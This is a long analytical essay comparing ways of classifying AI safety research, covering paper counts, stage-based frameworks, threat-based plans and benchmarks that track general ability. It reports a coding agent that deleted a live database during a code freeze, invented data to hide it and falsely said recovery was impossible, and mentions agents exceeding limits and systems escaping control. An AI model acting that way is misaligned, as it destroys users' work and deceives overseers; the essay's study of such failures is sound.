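Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. The mix changed too. (Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of idealised agents. The numbers of papers in brackets follow from the percentages.)

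| Group of topics | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |

Silva warned that shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50 papers. In 2020, with 34 papers, each one accounted for nearly three percentage points. Wilson intervals, which Silva uses for other counts, give an underlying share of 8% to 34% for six papers out of 34, and 39% to 71% for 19 out of 34. Interpretability's share fell to about a third, below the 39% to 71% range, so the fall is probably real, though its exact size is very uncertain.

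A topic's share of papers could also fall without researchers giving up on it. The number of interpretability papers multiplied about twentyfold. Even agent foundations had about as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, and its share collapsed because other topics grew. Silva attributes the shift to the spread of chatbots, which led to much more work on attacking language models and constraining them.

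The group that rose to 60% contains 1,206 papers over the six years. Of these, 549 are on robustness in roughly the 2021 sense, mostly red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Another 398 are listed under "capability control and unlearning" but are all about alignment training, so a third of the group would move to alignment under the 2021 scheme. The remaining 259 range from safeguards to evaluations and include 11 on dangerous capabilities. That is few given how much attention governments and companies give to tests for these capabilities, probably because they publish the results in reports rather than at conferences.

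### What counts as a safety paper?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives a very different picture. The study looked for problems that safety and ethics researchers share, and its safety sample has 1,780 papers from up to July 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started with an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers and added work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers whom earlier surveys had identified, among them the 2016 and 2021 papers. One author then read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels from a list of 70 mitigation strategies, which are interventions in the sense used here. Some of the totals follow.

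| Mitigation strategy | Papers |
|---|---|
| Generalising to unfamiliar data | 217 |
| Adversarial training | 131 |
| Robust and risk-averse reinforcement learning | 105 |
| Constrained and risk-averse reinforcement learning | 97 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 78 |
| Scalable oversight frameworks | 29 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 22 |

Constrained and risk-averse reinforcement learning, which grew out of safe exploration, has more than three times as many papers as scalable oversight. This is surprising, because AI laboratories talk a lot about oversight and little about exploration. Part of the explanation is that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted training on human feedback separately from scalable oversight, whereas Delaney and colleagues put both into their largest category. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also split risk-averse reinforcement learning between two strategies,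 one under robustness and one under "safety control". Since one paper could carry both labels, the number of separate papers could be anywhere from 105 to 202.

The totals cover Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's whole sample, which includes work more than a decade old, so reinforcement learning from before chatbots arrived counts as much as last year's research. They used the 2016 and 2021 papers to decide whose work to collect, so the sample probably contains more research in that tradition than a random one would. They acknowledged that nobody had checked the labels independently.

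Silva's count, by contrast, has no category for safe exploration. Silva chose a narrow definition of safety, centred on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, because companies' safety frameworks use it. Roytburg and Miller had followed the broader usage of 2021, and the two definitions give very different results. Silva found 1,882 papers that were in both collections and that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. Only 27.3% of them counted as safety under the narrow definition. Another 31.0% went to reliability, which includes the robustness of image classifiers, and 32.1% went to general machine learning, for which Silva's example is conservative reinforcement learning.

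Depending on the scheme, the same paper on a cautious robot can be central to safety research or outside it. This disagreement is larger than any about how to sort papers within the field. It also affects CSET's 4,406 papers on adversarial examples. Many of them are about altered images, which Silva would presumably not count as safety research.

A similar problem arises at the border with ethics. Silva mentions research showing that alignment training and filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. Sorting by intervention would put a study of alignment training under alignment, but the researchers presented it as ethics, and Silva's classifier labeled it that way too. Silva concedes that this result comes partly from the definitions, which assign most work on social bias to ethics. In a separate vocabulary check that did not depend on those definitions, only 3 of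 254 papers about race described the harm in the language of safety.

Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) drew the boundary differently again in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They used "alignment" for any adjustment of a model after its initial training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from feedback. Under this definition, training a chatbot to be more polite counts as alignment, but a theoretical paper about an agent's goals may not. Some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers came from Delaney and colleagues' collection, so the two counts are not independent.

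The IAPS survey covers only research on systems before their release, as Delaney and colleagues said themselves and Strauss and colleagues later pointed out in a May 2025 version of *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. We can therefore learn little from its 80 papers about the part of assurance that concerns systems in use.

### Staff, teams and reading lists

Counting papers gives one that two people wrote in a month the same weight as one that took a large team a year, so it helps to look at staff numbers too. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the latest in a yearly series on safety agendas, puts safety staff at below 5% of all employees at one large AI company, below 3% at two, below 2% at another and below 1% at a fifth. These figures are upper bounds and depend on who counts as safety staff. A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean more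 people, since 2% of a company with 10,000 employees is twice as many as 5% of one with 2,000.

The same review lists OpenAI's safety teams as Alignment, Safety Systems, Preparedness and Model Policy. Safety Systems includes teams for interpretability, safety oversight, pre-training safety, robustness, safety research and trustworthy AI, with another planned on misalignment. Robustness is a heading in both the 2018 and 2021 schemes, and alignment is a heading in the 2021 scheme. No team is called specification, assurance, monitoring or systemic safety. The teams for pre-training safety and model policy reflect how a company builds and releases a product, which none of the three schemes tried to describe.

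OpenAI's use of a few of the same words is weak evidence that it uses the schemes. Both words were common among researchers before 2021, and a company that attacks its own models and trains them to resist would probably call that work robustness anyway. Team names are also a poor guide to what their members work on.

Researchers who draw up lists for their colleagues rearrange the old headings. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is explicitly organised by research area rather than by threat model or stage in a model's life. Its section on alignment, a main heading from 2021, opens with the subheading "value learning & specification" and continues with scalable oversight. Specification was a main heading in 2018, and scalable oversight was one of the five problems from 2016. The post's author accepts that some categories overlap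 because the research areas do.

Outside the laboratories, the best sign that the categories were used is the term "systemic safety". Delaney and colleagues call the 2021 paper influential and cite it on systemic safety, together with a 2024 document from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They use the term in nearly the same sense as the 2021 paper. Because the phrase is more distinctive than "robustness", the institute's use of it is somewhat better evidence that people took it from the scheme.

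### Did the schemes change anyone's choices?

Roytburg and Miller say the 2016 paper defined a technical research agenda from which work on alignment and interpretability emerged. This is doubtful for interpretability, which the 2016 list left out. By Toner and Acharya's count, the most cited interpretability paper is Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, from 2014. Interpretability research then grew rapidly in the second half of the decade. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data-protection law may have encouraged European research by raising the prospect that companies would have to explain automated decisions.

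Robustness has a similar history. CSET's three clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014. Growth began slowly around 2015, after two papers had introduced adversarial examples, and became rapid around 2017, before Ortega and Maini published their scheme. The 2016 list came out before the rapid growth, but it set aside attacks on AI systems. Its robustness problem was distributional shift, which is not the subject of most of these papers.

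A fair test of influence would compare topics that a scheme named with similar topics that it left out, before and after publication. The counts allow only a crude version of this test. Interpretability research boomed although the 2016 list left it out, and side effects, which the list included, don't appear as a topic in either Delaney's or Silva's categories. Any effect of the 2021 scheme would be hard to separate from the effect of chatbots becoming popular, because safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580, soon after chatbots had reached a mass public.

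Delaney and colleagues offer a simpler account of what companies choose to study. They consider three incentives: a company's reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes its products more useful. Training on human feedback started as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive, and it belongs to the category with the most papers. Model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design offer companies much less, and those categories have three papers in total. The pattern fits the incentives well, though Delaney and colleagues made their own judgments of the incentives and already knew how many papers each category had.

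The categories' influence is clearest in the impact penalties, the gridworlds and Safety Gym, which all took up problems from the 2016 list. In these cases researchers found something in the list they could start on, as its makers had hoped. But this work is too small a part of a literature of thousands of papers to show up in such counts.

The categories could have more influence over funding, because one funder can support many teams. Delaney and colleagues, writing partly for funders, warned that the three neglected categories may progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics step in, and advised funders to make different bets from the companies. They also said that their survey alone could not identify good grants, since a topic may be neglected because it is unpromising. A funder who followed this advice would be using the eleven categories of 2024 rather than an earlier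 scheme.

Funders and companies also help define the categories. A 2022 document from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, was one of the seven sources for the IAPS categories. The same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for Arb Research's review. Part of Silva's list of topics came from Anthropic, and the list then helped to count Anthropic's own research. When a category in such a survey matches what a funder or company supports, it is most likely because that funder or company helped define it.

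## Why do recent frameworks sort by stage of a system's life?

Since 2025 several international groups have published frameworks that sort AI safety work by stage of a system's life, from its design to its use by the public. One of them, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee of eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted it before the conference, and it went through several rounds of changes in response to participants' comments.

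The committee had to combine the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 with at least 13 other research agendas, including Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. Researchers use words such as "alignment" in incompatible senses, and the contributors did not claim that their own definitions were better. Sorting work by when it happens avoids some of these disputes, because people who disagree about what alignment means can still agree on which work comes before a system's release and which comes after.

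The contributors gave defence in depth as their reason, meaning the layered protection that Hendrycks and colleagues had described in 2021. A developer can clean the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and monitor how people use the finished product. These layers apply at different stages of a system's life, so a framework that describes them easily ends up sorted by stage.

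### Three areas, then four

*The Singapore Consensus* groups technical research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is, so that people can decide whether to go ahead. Its topics include audits, tests for dangerous abilities and forecasts of effects on society. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well people carry out a task such as a cyberattack with and without an AI system's help. Another topic is metrology, the science of measurement, because current tests of AI are often imprecise and hard to repeat. The report also calls for secure facilities for outside evaluators. Ideally these would be double-blind, meaning the evaluator could not access the model's weights and the developer could not find out exactly which tests the evaluator ran.

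Development follows the engineering sequence of specification and validation, then design and implementation, then verification. This sequence keeps Russell and colleagues' distinction between choosing the right system to build and building it correctly. In design and implementation, researchers choose the data, train the model and build the system around it. In verification, they check the result by attacking it, proving things about it mathematically, or studying its internal workings.

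Control covers work on a system that already exists. It includes monitoring the system and stepping in when something goes wrong, for example with an off-switch. In 2025 it also included research on societal resilience, the ability to resist and recover from harm, and tracking AI across society with tools such as watermarks (hidden marks in AI-generated content) and logs of what agents do. The contributors cited Ashby's law, a principle from the study of feedback and control, which holds that a controller generally needs at least as much complexity as the thing it controls. They concluded that human operators' speed, expertise and attention naturally limit what people can control.

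A second conference, in May 2026, led to a new edition that July. It has four areas, because the contributors took societal resilience out of control and made it a separate area. They explained that incidents of misuse and malfunction had kept growing, which showed that efforts to prevent harm were not enough by themselves. They also pointed to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and then retrain or strip of filters. By common benchmarks, these models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If such a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, much of the remaining defence would lie outside the model, for example with companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

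The tracking of AI across society moved to the new area along with resilience, and so did the monitoring of users, which had counted as monitoring of a system in 2025. Moving user monitoring is harder to justify. A company checks its customers' requests for signs of misuse on its own service, with much the same tools that it uses to check the model's answers, and the checks on answers stayed in the control category.

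The 2025 Singapore Consensus combines two stages of a system's life (development and control) with a kind of work (assessment) and a place where work happens (society). Risk assessment isn't quite a stage, since many of its methods need a system that people are already using. The Consensus compares field tests of AI to drug trials, which begin with small, controlled groups and expand gradually. Resilience isn't really a stage either, since a hospital can practise working without its computers before anyone has built the model that an attacker will use.

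### Where the older categories went

Most of the older categories have a place in the new scheme, but several of them come apart.

| Older heading | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects and reward hacking (2016) | Development, under specification | Same |
| Scalable oversight (2016) | Control | Same |
| Safe exploration (2016) | No heading | No heading |
| Specification (2018) | Development | Same |
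| Robustness (2018 and 2021) | Development, split between training and testing | Same |
| Enforcement, a part of assurance (2018) | Control | Same |
| Monitoring of a running system (2018 and 2021) | Control | Control, but monitoring of users is under societal resilience |
| Tests for hazardous abilities (2021) | Risk assessment | Same |
| Honesty (2021) | Development | Same |
| Systemic safety (2021) | Control, under societal resilience, and partly risk assessment | Societal resilience, and partly risk assessment |

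Alignment was a main heading in 2021 but is not a separate area in either edition. The contributors used the word to mean making AI behave as people intend, on the grounds that scientists still can't say what goals, if any, today's systems have. Work called alignment is spread across specification, training and control.

Systemic safety has also split. Most of it fits under societal resilience, but how a company runs itself comes under risk assessment, as "system safety". This includes, for example, whether staff who discover worrying behaviour can report it to senior managers. The management failure at Uber, which had no place on the 2016 list, fits under system safety.

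Interpretability does not fit neatly into one stage because it is useful at several. In 2025 the contributors put it under verification, but under design they also suggested using it to find out what a model takes to be true, and they listed a model's internal activity among the things a monitor can watch during use. In 2026 they divided the topic. Research on a model's internal workings stayed under verification, the study of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer went to control, and the tracing of behaviour back to particular training data went to the training part of development. Each move makes sense alone, but a count of papers under the interpretability heading would fall between the two editions even if no researcher had changed subject.

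### Maps of tools and safeguards

Some stage-based maps cover the tools available to developers instead of the research still to be done. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University held a meeting on open models with more than 45 experts. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the results and includes a grid of safety tools. The rows are five kinds of hazard: harm to children, other harmful content, bias, loss of privacy, and attacks on the model such as jailbreaks. The columns are five steps a developer takes after the base model exists: preparing data, tuning the model, filtering, evaluation, and monitoring.

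A table with hazards as rows and steps as columns makes gaps easy to find. In the row on bias, the group listed datasets and evaluation tools but nothing for tuning, filtering or monitoring. In the row on harm to children, the filters depend on databases of known abuse images, so they miss new and AI-generated ones, and the group knew of no open benchmark dedicated to this hazard. A funder could use the table as a starting point, though an empty box shows only that the group listed no tool, and the list was already going out of date when it was published.

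The columns overlap in places. In the privacy row, a tool that finds and removes personal details appears under both data preparation and filtering. In the row on attacks, the monitoring box refers back to the filters. François and colleagues warned that real work is often less linear than their grid. They left out most pre-training work because their readers start from someone else's finished model. They also left out alignment methods because most of these serve purposes other than safety. This is a large omission, since it excludes training on human feedback, which belongs to the category with the most papers in the survey by Delaney and colleagues.

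The International AI Safety Report has also moved toward sorting by stage. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* groups technical safeguards into three stages of the development life cycle, the last of which includes tools such as watermarks that help detect misuse after release. The update compares the layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, with societal resilience as the final slice, but leaves discussion of resilience to the 2026 report.

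The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the idea of layers, giving the example of a safety-trained model combined with input and output filters and other content monitors. It warns that some safeguards are much less common, less effective or less proven in the real world than others, and that attackers still succeed at a high rate. A diagram of layers can easily obscure both points. The report also has a separate section on open-weight models, a category based on the type of model that cuts across the stages.

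These frameworks share sources and people, so their agreement doesn't show that researchers in general think of their work in stages. The Singapore committee took its structure from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025. Bengio chaired that report and sat on the committee, and some of the Singapore contributors have worked on other frameworks of this kind.

### Who must act, and when

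Sorting by stage is useful mainly because each stage has its own decisions and people who can make them. Only the developer can choose the training data. The company that runs the service can watch how customers use it, and a government can prepare hospitals for an attack. Under the EU's AI Act and the companies' own commitments, developers have to identify and assess risks, and the results affect whether they may release a system. An auditor, or a regulator reading a safety case, can therefore ask for particular evidence at a particular time, whereas a heading such as "robustness" doesn't indicate when evidence is due.

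Open-weight models show why the timing of a safeguard matters. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer filter requests or switch the model off. The 2025 Singapore Consensus reported that attackers could often undo the best available tamper protections with only dozens of steps of further training on harmful data. The developer therefore has to prevent harm largely before release, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A filter or monitor that protects a closed model may be useless for an open one, and a list of interventions without stages does not show this.

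*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in identifying who should act, naming for each unsolved problem those best placed to work on it, such as developers, regulators or standards bodies. It sorted the problems by the stages of the risk-management process found in international standards: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. An organisation can go through this process many times during the life of one system. The paper also distinguished problems that lack a scientific consensus, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems with an agreed answer that companies have not put into practice. More research would help build a consensus, but it would do little to make companies use a method they already know.

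Sorting by stage is less useful to a regulator responsible for one kind of harm. Evidently for this reason, the 2026 Singapore framework includes a guide for policymakers arranged by subject, such as child safety and cyber misuse. The guide's entry on biological and chemical security lists five topics from three of the framework's four areas. Without the guide, an official working on that subject would have to collect these topics from the main text.

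### Methods that belong to several stages

A drawback of sorting by stage is that the same work can fit two categories. The 2025 contributors drew their three areas as overlapping circles and explained the overlap between development and control with a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. If "the system" means the language model alone, the filter acts on it from outside and counts as control. If the system includes the filter, building the filter is part of development. (The caption assigns the two cases to development and risk assessment, but this looks like a slip, since the sentence before it concerns development and control.) The engineers write the same code in either case, so two careful readers could reasonably classify it differently.

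A possible way around this is to divide measures by what they act on, as Ziosi and colleagues do for risk reduction: the data, the model, the system around the model, or the wider ecosystem. The filter would presumably count as a system-level measure whenever it was built. However, this division does not show when to act. Their paper also has no section on monitoring, because the standards treat it as an activity that runs through every stage, and Ziosi and colleagues left out such activities to keep the work manageable.

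Red-teaming is harder to classify than the filter. In *The Singapore Consensus*, attacks on a system help to find loopholes in its specification, supply examples for training, and test the finished product. Suppose a field has 100 papers, of which 40 are only about training, 30 are only about testing, and 30 are about finding attacks that are useful for both. If a cataloguer files the attack papers under testing, training has 40 papers and testing has 60. Filing them under training gives 70 and 30, and counting them in both places gives 70 and 60, a total of 130. A funder looking for the neglected stage would pick training from the first count and testing from the second, although the research is the same.

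The boundary at release has also become harder to draw. The Singapore contributors described control as work on a system after its deployment, but OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits during an evaluation in July 2026 and a training run in September, so the company needed monitoring while it was still developing and testing its models. The 2026 contributors recognised part of this problem. They noted that developers first use their most capable models inside the company, including to build new models and check their safety. They placed research on making outsiders aware of this internal use under societal resilience, although the public may not yet have access to the systems.

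## Does sorting by intervention guide research better than sorting by threat?

Sorting by stage helps to decide who must act and when, but not which problems are worth working on. Some researchers choose problems by starting from a danger, and others from a method. Applying both approaches to the same real failure is a good way to compare them.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. He said the agent then invented reports and user data to cover up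 the deletion and claimed that recovery was impossible.

That last claim was false. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also undoes database changes. Vanlightly, a software engineer, wrote that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, said the company had backups, and wrote that such a thing "should never be possible".

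Much of the rest depends on Lemkin's own account. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's description of its motives is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the data loss permanent, which is wrong if Vanlightly is right.

The table shows where each of the incident's three parts would most naturally go in the older schemes, though a careful reader might fill in some cells differently.

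| Scheme | Deletion during the freeze | Invented reports and data | False claim that recovery was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Side effect | Reward hacking, if training rewarded work that only looked finished | No clear place |
| 2018 | Assurance (enforcement) | Specification | Robustness (recovery) |
| 2021 | Alignment | Monitoring (honesty) | Monitoring (honesty or calibration) |

An engineer using the 2016 list would ask what the agent's objective had left out. Because Lemkin had stated the rule, the engineer would then ask whether training had ever penalised changes that nobody asked for. That is worth investigating, but the list has no heading for the simpler question of why an agent still in development could write to a live database.

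The 2018 scheme leads to that question quickly. Lemkin's freeze was a sentence in the agent's instructions, and nothing enforced it. A lock on the database would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent was trying to do, and Masad's remark implies that Replit should have had one. The scheme is less helpful in explaining why the agent ignored a clear instruction, because the behaviour alone doesn't show whether it misread the instruction or had learned to disregard it.

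In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended research on agents that obey constraints and prefer easily reversible actions to irreversible ones. Lemkin needed an agent that did both, and the work on honesty covers the false reports. The lock fits less well, because although systemic safety deals with the software around an AI system, they mainly meant using machine learning to defend that software, not deciding which databases an agent may access.

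### Four areas of risk

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a plan organised by type of danger, although its own researchers had introduced the categories of specification, robustness and assurance in 2018. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks of severe harm, meaning harm that would significantly damage humanity, into four areas. It takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

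| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | The user is an adversary | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | A model gives answers that convince its overseers but that it knows to be wrong |
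| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | The world is complex | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that it didn't know needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems produce a harm together, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | People gradually hand political and economic decisions to AI |

Shah and colleagues wrote that their risk areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave things out. They grouped dangers that call for similar countermeasures. For example, the first International AI Safety Report discusses loss of control as a single risk, but Shah and colleagues divide it into three. If a person deliberately sets an AI system loose, they count it as misuse, because the defences resemble those against terrorists. If the system escapes control by itself, it is misalignment,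 and if society slowly gives up control, it is a structural risk. Their plan, the best-known company plan organised by threat, therefore depends on first judging which dangers call for similar interventions.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what a system knows, using "know" very broadly. A harmful output counts as misalignment if its cause lies in the model or its training, even if the model couldn't describe that cause. It counts as a mistake if the cause lies in circumstances the model had no information about. Their example of a mistake is a normally funny joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral and hasn't said so.

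Lemkin's agent had been told to freeze the code, so deleting the database looks like misalignment. It would be closer to a mistake if the agent could not have known that its command would affect live data instead of a test copy. Inventing user data is misalignment on almost any interpretation. The claim about recovery could be misalignment or a mistake, depending on whether the agent had Replit's documentation. Researchers would need records of what the agent could see to settle these points.

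For misalignment, Shah and colleagues recommend better oversight and training on a wider range of situations. For mistakes, they recommend more capable systems, keeping AI out of extremely high-stakes settings, gradual release, and "shields", which check each action before the system carries it out. A shield on the database would have prevented the deletion whether the cause was misalignment or a mistake, so the engineer could choose the right intervention without first identifying the threat.

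The plan would not have covered the incident anyway. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from them unlikely. They set structural risks aside because each needs its own solution and often new institutions. They also exclude harms that happen regularly, such as car crashes.

Their account of misalignment removes one difficulty with the 2018 scheme. They say misalignment has two sources, specification gaming (roughly what others call reward hacking) and goal misgeneralisation. They treat both as ways to end up with a system that knowingly does the wrong thing, so they don't have to decide whether goal misgeneralisation is a failure of specification or of robustness.

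### The case for starting from threats

Sorting by threat gives researchers a way to decide how much safety is enough. In the DeepMind plan, researchers working on misuse first describe who might cause severe harm and how. They then set a capability threshold, the level at which a model would significantly help such a person, and test whether the model is near it. If it is, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, watching for misuse, restricting access and protecting the weights. A team then tries to break the safeguards, and its results go into a safety case.

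Suppose a team cuts the success rate of attacks on a chatbot from 10% to 1%. Under the heading of robustness, this is progress whatever the model can do. In the misuse plan, its value depends on whether the model can help someone build a weapon. If it can't, 10% may have been tolerable, but if it can, 1% may be far too high against an attacker willing to try a thousand times.

Sorting by threat also shows where research plans are missing. Shah and colleagues define structural risks but offer no technical programme for them, noting only that better alignment methods would make solutions easier to carry out. A list of interventions rarely reveals such gaps, because its headings come from work that people already do or have proposed.

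A third advantage of sorting by threat is that it separates mistakes from deliberate attacks, which need different tests. Testing an agent on hundreds of ordinary jobs will reveal many of its slips, but an attacker will look for the job that nobody tested. Shah and colleagues therefore rely on standard engineering against mistakes, but give the team that tests defences against misuse extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. The 2018 and 2021 schemes put both unusual weather and determined attackers under "robustness", although testing a system against one gives little evidence of how it will handle the other.

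An intervention can reduce one danger while increasing another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment can do this. A model that reliably does what people want is less likely to pursue aims of its own, but it is also a better tool for someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, but that many current ones plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They do not measure any actual rise in misuse, but a researcher who counted progress only under "alignment" would overlook this risk.

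However, threat categories also overlap. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also divide risks by cause, to find the points where people can intervene. Their categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They treat accidents as something that makes every other risk worse, whereas Shah and colleagues give mistakes their own area. The case of Lemkin's database could therefore fall into different categories under the two schemes. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that many documented risks don't fit neatly under any one cause.

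### The case for starting from interventions

The DeepMind plan gives evidence that one method can address several threats. Monitoring is used both to detect dangerous users, in the section on misuse, and to detect dangerous behaviour by the model, in the section on misalignment. Shah and colleagues also list research that strengthens several defences at once, including interpretability and better estimates of a model's uncertainty. If a company assigned misuse and misalignment to separate teams, both would need a monitor and might well duplicate the work.

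One of their design proposals is that an AI system should check with the user before taking any important and irreversible action. This is part of the plan for misalignment, but it would help just as much against mistakes. Lemkin had asked for something very similar.

Sorting by method also matches the way people acquire skills. An expert in adversarial training could use the same techniques against altered pictures and hostile prompts. Few people are experts in misuse as a whole, because it involves biology, computer security and criminal behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues expected most of their readers to be technical machine-learning researchers, so even under systemic safety, where they considered policy work essential, they chose problems that those readers could work on.

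The strongest argument for sorting by intervention may be that threat scenarios go out of date. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues postponed work on several threats that they judged not yet close enough to plan for. One was goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it reasons about a task. They considered this unlikely for the time being because models were still poor at learning new concepts during use, based partly on results from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 97.5% on the original version for Claude Opus 5. Solving puzzles doesn't show that a model's goals will drift, and Shah and colleagues had advised closely watching models' ability to learn new concepts. But a researcher who had relied on the earlier ARC-AGI results would have had to reconsider within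 about 15 months, while a researcher building monitors would have had much less to change.

The better scheme therefore depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model needs research sorted by threat, because it has to judge whether particular people could use the model to cause particular harms. Sorting by intervention is more useful to a student choosing a speciality or a laboratory planning several years of work, because lists of threats can change faster than people can build skills and tools.

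### Must research lead directly to a failure?

Hendrycks and Mazeika went further and objected to asking every researcher for a direct link to a particular failure. In their view, that demand assumes linear causality, in which one event triggers the next until something breaks. They point out that accidents also have diffuse causes, such as a company's safety culture, the cost of adding safety features, the resources of its safety team and pressure from competitors. Someone who makes a safety feature cheaper may prevent many accidents without being able to identify which ones.

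Replit's case supports the premise. The agent ignored an instruction, could write to live data, and gave false advice about recovery that Lemkin believed for a time. Removing any one of these factors would have improved the outcome, so none was the sole cause.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, though, because people can describe a link that runs through several causes. Take some invented numbers. An agent issues a destructive command in 1 session out of 1,000, half of those commands reach live data, and the backup fails 1 time in 10. The chance of permanent loss is

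$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}.$$

When risk is a product of factors, halving any one of them halves the risk. An engineer who improves backups can therefore explain exactly how the work helps without claiming that bad backups cause database deletions.

Feedback makes such claims less certain. Suppose the better backups fail only 1 time in 20, but managers feel safer and let every destructive command reach live data. The risk is then 1/1000 × 1 × 1/20, or 1 in 20,000, the same as before the improvement. Hendrycks and Mazeika are right that an analysis of the backups alone would miss this. But the remedy is to include the managers in the analysis, which is a stricter requirement than a direct link.

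The best reply to them is that some link to risk is necessary, since almost any improvement to AI has a diffuse benefit. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, and a faster chip leaves more time for tests. If remote and indirect effects are enough, a company can call nearly all its research safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to avoid this, so they designed a form on which researchers explain how a paper bears on existential risk, and they urged researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. Under a sensible version of the demand, researchers would state which factor their work changes, in which direction, and what result would show that it had failed.

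### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which quantified part of this demand. It examined whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable in general. The paper calls it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test. After rescaling the columns so that no test dominated, they found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, called the first principal component or $PC_1$. Each model's general ability is then

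$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Ren and colleagues then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this number matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

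| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Ethics, knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Ethics, behaviour | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | −66.8% |
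| Bias | Three benchmarks | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Robustness, older text tests | Three benchmarks | 45.8% to 81.5% |
| Robustness, jailbreaks | Three attacks | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Dangerous knowledge | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | −87.5% to −81.1% |

About half of the benchmarks largely tracked general ability, and a benchmark's heading was a poor guide to whether it did. The robustness heading includes some tests on which models improve as they grow and others on which they don't. The contrast is even sharper for image classifiers, where ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on naturally confusing pictures and −41.8% with resistance to deliberately altered ones.

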